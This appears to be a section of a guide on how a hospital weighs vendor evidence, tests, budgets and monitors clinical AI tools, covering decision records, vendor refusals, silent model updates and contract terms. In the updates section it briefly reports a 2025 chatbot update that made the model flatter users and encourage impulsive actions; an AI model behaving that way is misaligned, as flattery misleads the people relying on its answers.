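Vendor evidence can *replace* local work, so that the hospital only has to read the evidence; *reduce* it, so that a smaller test is enough; or only *inform* it, by showing staff where to look. To decide which applies, the hospital can ask whether the claim could be false there even if everything in the document is true. An audit showing that the vendor's servers are secure applies to every customer, but doctors elsewhere may miss a tool's errors even if doctors at a university hospital caught most of them.

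| Claim | Best vendor evidence | Effect on local work | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hosting is secure | Security audit that covers the product | Replaces | All customers share the servers |
| The vendor handles data as agreed | Same audit, list of suppliers | Reduces | The hospital chooses what to send and how to set up accounts |
| The vendor develops the product carefully | Management certificate as an AI provider | Replaces | The hospital could not inspect this itself |
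| The system works in general | Clearance, independent tests at several sites | Replaces if the version matches, otherwise reduces | One good test serves everyone |
| It works on these patients | Results for similar patients and equipment | Reduces | Patients and equipment differ |
| It fits this workflow | Setup guide, other customers' experience | Informs | The vendor has not seen the workflow |
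| Reviewers catch its errors | Studies of other users | Informs | Skill and time vary |
| It still works after updates | Vendor's tests of each release | Reduces | An update can affect sites differently |

PIC/S's draft *Annex 11* asks medicine makers for a similar judgement. Under clause 9.9, a vendor may supply some or all of the test documents. The company must then consider whether those documents cover the version it installed and suit its own processes, or whether to repeat some or all of the testing.

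A system can work well overall but poorly on one group of patients. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, reviewed tools that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Among people without active disease, one tool correctly cleared 87.3% of those who had never had tuberculosis but only 37.3% of those who had, since old scars can look like active disease. Some results hold across evaluations. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* cites three earlier evaluations of a tool that finds blood clots in the lungs. Specificity was at least 99.6% in all three, while sensitivity ranged from 82.5% to 95.5%. A hospital with little time could therefore focus its own test on missed clots.

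Workflow problems may not appear in accuracy figures. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, a hospital's tool had a sensitivity of 84.6%, but this excluded the 13 scans, out of 59, that the tool failed to process. If clots were as common in those scans as in the rest, the tool caught only about 66% of all clots. In a later period, it failed to process 6 of 46 scans and had a sensitivity of 90.9% on the rest, which means it caught about 79% of all clots by the same calculation.

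### How the answer changes with the tier

For a top-tier use, the hospital should test the system with its own patients, workflow and reviewers, however good the vendor's evidence is. A fault could kill someone before monitoring revealed it. For a middle-tier use, good results from similar hospitals can justify a smaller local test, provided a person approves each output. For a bottom-tier use, the hospital may choose to leave some claims untested.

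The policy chatbot is the hardest case. A ten-hour check would remove about 0.2 points of harm a year, while ten hours on the X-ray tool would remove about 3. Employees can also look up the policy themselves. But the vendor has never seen the hospital's policies, so its tests can't show whether the chatbot answers questions about them correctly. The chatbot's low severity rating is also based on ordinary questions. A nurse who has just been pricked by a used needle might ask it what to do, and a wrong answer could delay preventive HIV drugs, which must be started within about three days.

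The hospital can deal with this by blocking questions about injuries, medicines and emergencies, and having the chatbot link every answer to its source policy. With those limits, the vendor's security report and general test results are enough, because an undetected wrong answer would do little harm. If the vendor can't block such questions, the hospital should run the ten-hour check, starting with those questions. *Draft Annex 11 Section 7*, a practitioner's commentary on the European draft, adds that even a low-risk system needs a documented assessment to justify the lighter approach. A one-paragraph assessment would be enough for the chatbot.

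The no-show predictor needs a small check because its errors affect patients. The hospital already records who missed each appointment. Staff can take ten hours to compare last year's predictions with those records and calculate separate results for patients who depend on public transport.

### The hospital's final plan

Suppose the hospital receives current security reports for the sepsis alert, the X-ray tool and the billing software. Alder Records also finds a report, from the company it bought, that covers the visit-note tool up to August 2026. Each report saves 20 hours of work on hosting, accounts and secure connections. For the sepsis alert, this reduces the time spent reading the vendor's evidence and setting up the two test runs. The six checks now need 420 hours instead of 500, and cutting the no-show check from 30 hours to 10 brings the total to 400.

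This meets the budget but leaves no time for the 20 hours of monitoring and other basic controls, or for new tests after an update. The hospital therefore relies on vendor evidence for the chatbot and takes another 20 hours from the billing check, because a wrong code costs money but doesn't injure anyone.

| Use of time | Original hours | With vendor reports and a smaller no-show check | Final plan |
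|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | 160 | 140 | 140 |
| X-ray triage | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Visit notes | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Billing codes | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| No-show prediction | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Policy chatbot | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Basic controls for all six | | | 20 |
| Reserve for updates | | | 10 |
| **Total** | **500** | **400** | **400** |

Without the vendor reports, the hospital could check only three systems and run the basic controls. It can now check five, two of them less thoroughly than it first planned, and keep ten hours in reserve. If Alder had not found the report, the visit-note check would have needed 20 more hours, probably taken from billing.

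### The record for the X-ray tool

The hospital should be able to fit its reasons for each decision on one page. This is an invented record for the X-ray tool:

- **Use:** flag possible collapsed lungs on adults' frontal X-rays from the emergency department's fixed machine
- **Version and tier:** 4.2, top tier
- **Decision, December 2026:** approved for daytime use; switched off at night until flags reach the remote reading service in a test
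- **Owner:** head of radiology
- **Approved by:** chief medical officer
- **Next review:** December 2027, or earlier if something reopens the decision

| Claim | Evidence | Gap | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | SOC 2 type 2 report to June 2026, tool in scope | Report leaves account closure to the hospital | IT closes accounts on an employee's last day |
| Data handling | Same report; contract bars training on hospital images | Report excludes the hosting company | Get the host's report by March |
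| Development | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a provider | No minimum accuracy | Local test |
| General performance | FDA clearance for this version and use; vendor test at five hospitals | Vendor chose the hospitals | Local test |
| These patients | Flagged 52 of 60 past cases (87%, range 76% to 93%); target was 80% | Few cases in patients over 80 | Monthly search for missed cases |
| Workflow | Flags reached the daytime queue in a silent run | Flags did not reach the remote service | Off at night; staff phone about urgent images |
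| Review | Radiologist reads every image | Unflagged images may wait longer | One-hour limit on waiting |
| Updates | Vendor gives 30 days' notice | Hospital cannot refuse an update | Rerun stored images after each update |

The night-time fault would not appear in any of the vendor's documents. The hospital can still use the tool by day and switch it off at night, which removes the risk from the known fault. Clause 9.8 of the draft Annex 11 similarly allows conditional approval when a system has missed some criteria, provided the company first documents why the shortcomings will not affect patients, product quality or data, and then follows up on the unfinished work.

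### When a vendor refuses evidence

A vendor may refuse because the evidence is secret, because it would take time to prepare or because it doesn't exist. The hospital should ask which, and set a deadline so that a slow reply doesn't become a refusal by default. It then has four options:

- **Limit the use.** This suits missing evidence about a particular group, whom the hospital can exclude, or about data. If Alder won't say where recordings go, the hospital can keep the tool out of psychiatric consultations.
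- **Add review.** This works only if a reviewer can see the error. Doctors can check a note more carefully, but that won't protect the recording. It also takes a lot of their time.
- **Negotiate.** The hospital can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, accept a summary or ask for a different document. Large cloud companies generally don't let customers audit them, for example, and *Draft Annex 11 Section 7* suggests using their certificates and audit reports instead.
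- **Decline the system.** This is the right choice for a top-tier use if the vendor shares no evidence and the hospital can't test the system itself. It should first compare the system with current practice, which may be worse.

When negotiating, the hospital can point out that a refusal would take up several extra hours of doctors' time a day, which may persuade the vendor to share its test results. PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026) points out that the hospital remains answerable for the system whichever option it chooses.

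### What updates have changed

An update that improves a system in general can still make it worse at a particular site. Codlin, Vo and colleagues ran two versions of a tuberculosis tool on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, 2025). The newer version had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.78 instead of 0.76. But it tended to give higher scores, so a clinic that kept its old threshold would have sent many more people for follow-up tests.

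| | Old version, old threshold | New version, old threshold | New version, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with tuberculosis (of 280) | 253 | 270 | 253 |
| Flagged, without tuberculosis (of 2,428) | 1,315 | 1,868 | 1,380 |
| Specificity | 45.8% | 23.1% | 43.2% |

With the old threshold, the new version would have led to 570 more tests and found 17 more cases. A new threshold brought the results close to those of the old version. The exact figures would differ in ordinary screening, because the study included few people with normal X-rays. Codlin and colleagues criticise developers for giving users little guidance on what has changed between versions.

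Refusing every update would also be a mistake. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared two versions of a breast cancer tool on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the 737 cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. But it lowered the score of 11 of those cancers from the highest level, and it was no better at spotting cancers that appeared between screenings.

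A hosted language model can change without a new name or version number. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT more likely to flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in the company's tests and in a trial with users, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance and began reversing it three days after completing the rollout. According to *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, the fault never affected the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. Staff who used ChatGPT directly could therefore have seen a problem that a vendor's product did not have.

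Answers can also get worse when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. The peak on Amazon's cloud service was 0.18%, so two hospitals could have had different results from the same model depending on where their vendors ran it. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline, and the company investigated after users kept complaining.

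Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a later decline to three product changes, including new background instructions meant to shorten answers. The API was not affected. A record of the model's name would not have shown any of these changes, so a vendor's version records should also include the product's settings and instructions.

It is hard to say how common silent changes are. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted model connections from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words or word fragments. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or about 0.86 per connection per year, and none at OpenAI. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others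 did not reply. The method is very sensitive, but it doesn't show whether answers got better or worse, or whether the model or the equipment changed.

There is some evidence that such differences matter for medical text. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) had models extract events such as deaths and hospital stays from 1,046 transcripts of calls about heart patients. Results varied more between versions of GPT-4 than with a specialised model the researchers had built.

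### What reopens the decision

Because the hospital judged each claim separately, it can usually recheck only the ones a change affects.

| Event | What to check again | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Model or product update | Performance, workflow and review | Rerun stored cases |
| New use | Everything except hosting and development | Write an intended-use statement and score the use |
| Different patients or equipment | Performance on these patients | Compare recent outputs with earlier ones |
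| Serious incident | The claim that failed, and the ranking | Limit or stop the use |
| Lapsed certificate or report | The claims it supported | Ask for a current one, with a deadline |

A lapsed security report, for instance, is no reason to doubt last year's accuracy test. But a new use can change the whole ranking. If an update lets the visit-note tool order tests by itself, the hospital would have to move hours to the tool from lower-ranked systems or keep the new feature off.

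The hospital may also need to revisit a decision when its own equipment changes. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested several breast cancer models on images from scanners with old and updated software. After the scanner update, two models did better and one did worse. The radiology department should therefore tell the tool's owner before changing an X-ray machine or its settings.

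Some testers save time by not retesting after minor fixes. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, changes to a model's structure led to a new accuracy test, while corrections to its code did not. This is reasonable if the changes are classified correctly. But Anthropic's routing fault became much worse after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, so even an update that seems minor deserves a quick check.

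### Contract terms

The hospital can check a change only if it knows about it. Five contract terms would help:

- **Notice of changes.** The vendor announces new features and changes to the product, model or hosting company in advance. *Draft Annex 11 Section 7* gives 30 days as an example for ordinary changes and 48 hours for critical updates.
- **Version records.** The vendor can say which product version, model, settings and host were in use on any date, so that staff can trace an error.
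- **Test access.** The hospital can try a new version before release and return to the old one if it fails. Clause 7.5 of the draft Annex 11 includes agreement on testing before release, though not a right to return.
- **Incident reports.** The vendor reports faults that could affect the hospital, even if another customer found them.
- **Current evidence.** The vendor renews its security reports and certificates, and the hospital may leave without penalty if they lapse.

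A small hospital may not get all five. It should ask first for notice and incident reports, which are easy for the vendor to provide, and insist on test access for top-tier uses. To give notice of changes that its own model supplier doesn't announce, a vendor has to monitor for them. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly monitoring at about $0.14 a year per connection. Their method works only where the supplier reveals the model's word probabilities, which was true of 23% of the connections they could reach on one large service. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method, tried on 131 connections, that needs only the model's answers.

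### A small monitoring routine

Once a month, the owner of each top- or middle-tier system should read staff complaints and count the system's outputs. In the Ho Chi Minh City data, the update raised the share of people flagged from 58% to 79%, a change a clinic could have noticed by counting, without knowing who had tuberculosis. Someone should also subscribe to the status pages of the main model suppliers. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) warned users of a possible problem on 27 October, while the company was still investigating.

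After each update, staff rerun a fixed set of cases and compare the results with the previous version's. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure:

*share changed = cases with a different outcome ÷ cases rerun*

Suppose the X-ray tool changes its decision on 12 of 200 stored images, or 6%. The radiologist needs to look at only those 12. The changes may be improvements, so the 6% alone is not a reason to reject the update. For visit notes, counting changed decisions could miss a serious fault, because the tool still produces a note even if the dose is wrong, so staff have to grade the notes as they did in the first test.

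In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend setting limits in advance for each kind of risk, since a better average can hide a dangerous decline in one area. They tried this with 25 programming tasks on seven Claude models. One model's database code passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. They suspected an unannounced change but could not rule out ordinary variation between answers. A hospital should therefore rerun a failed case several times before blaming an update.

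*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a stop. For the X-ray tool, the hospital could investigate if the monthly share of flagged images doubles or halves, and switch the tool off if an update misses more than three of the collapsed lungs that the old version caught.

The ten-hour reserve covers about four rounds of 20 stored consultations, at five minutes per note, and leaves about three hours for the X-ray tool and other systems. If an update put a wrong dose in 10% of notes, a round of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one wrong dose. If it affected only 2%, the chance would be 33%, so doctors still need an easy way to report errors they find when they sign their notes.
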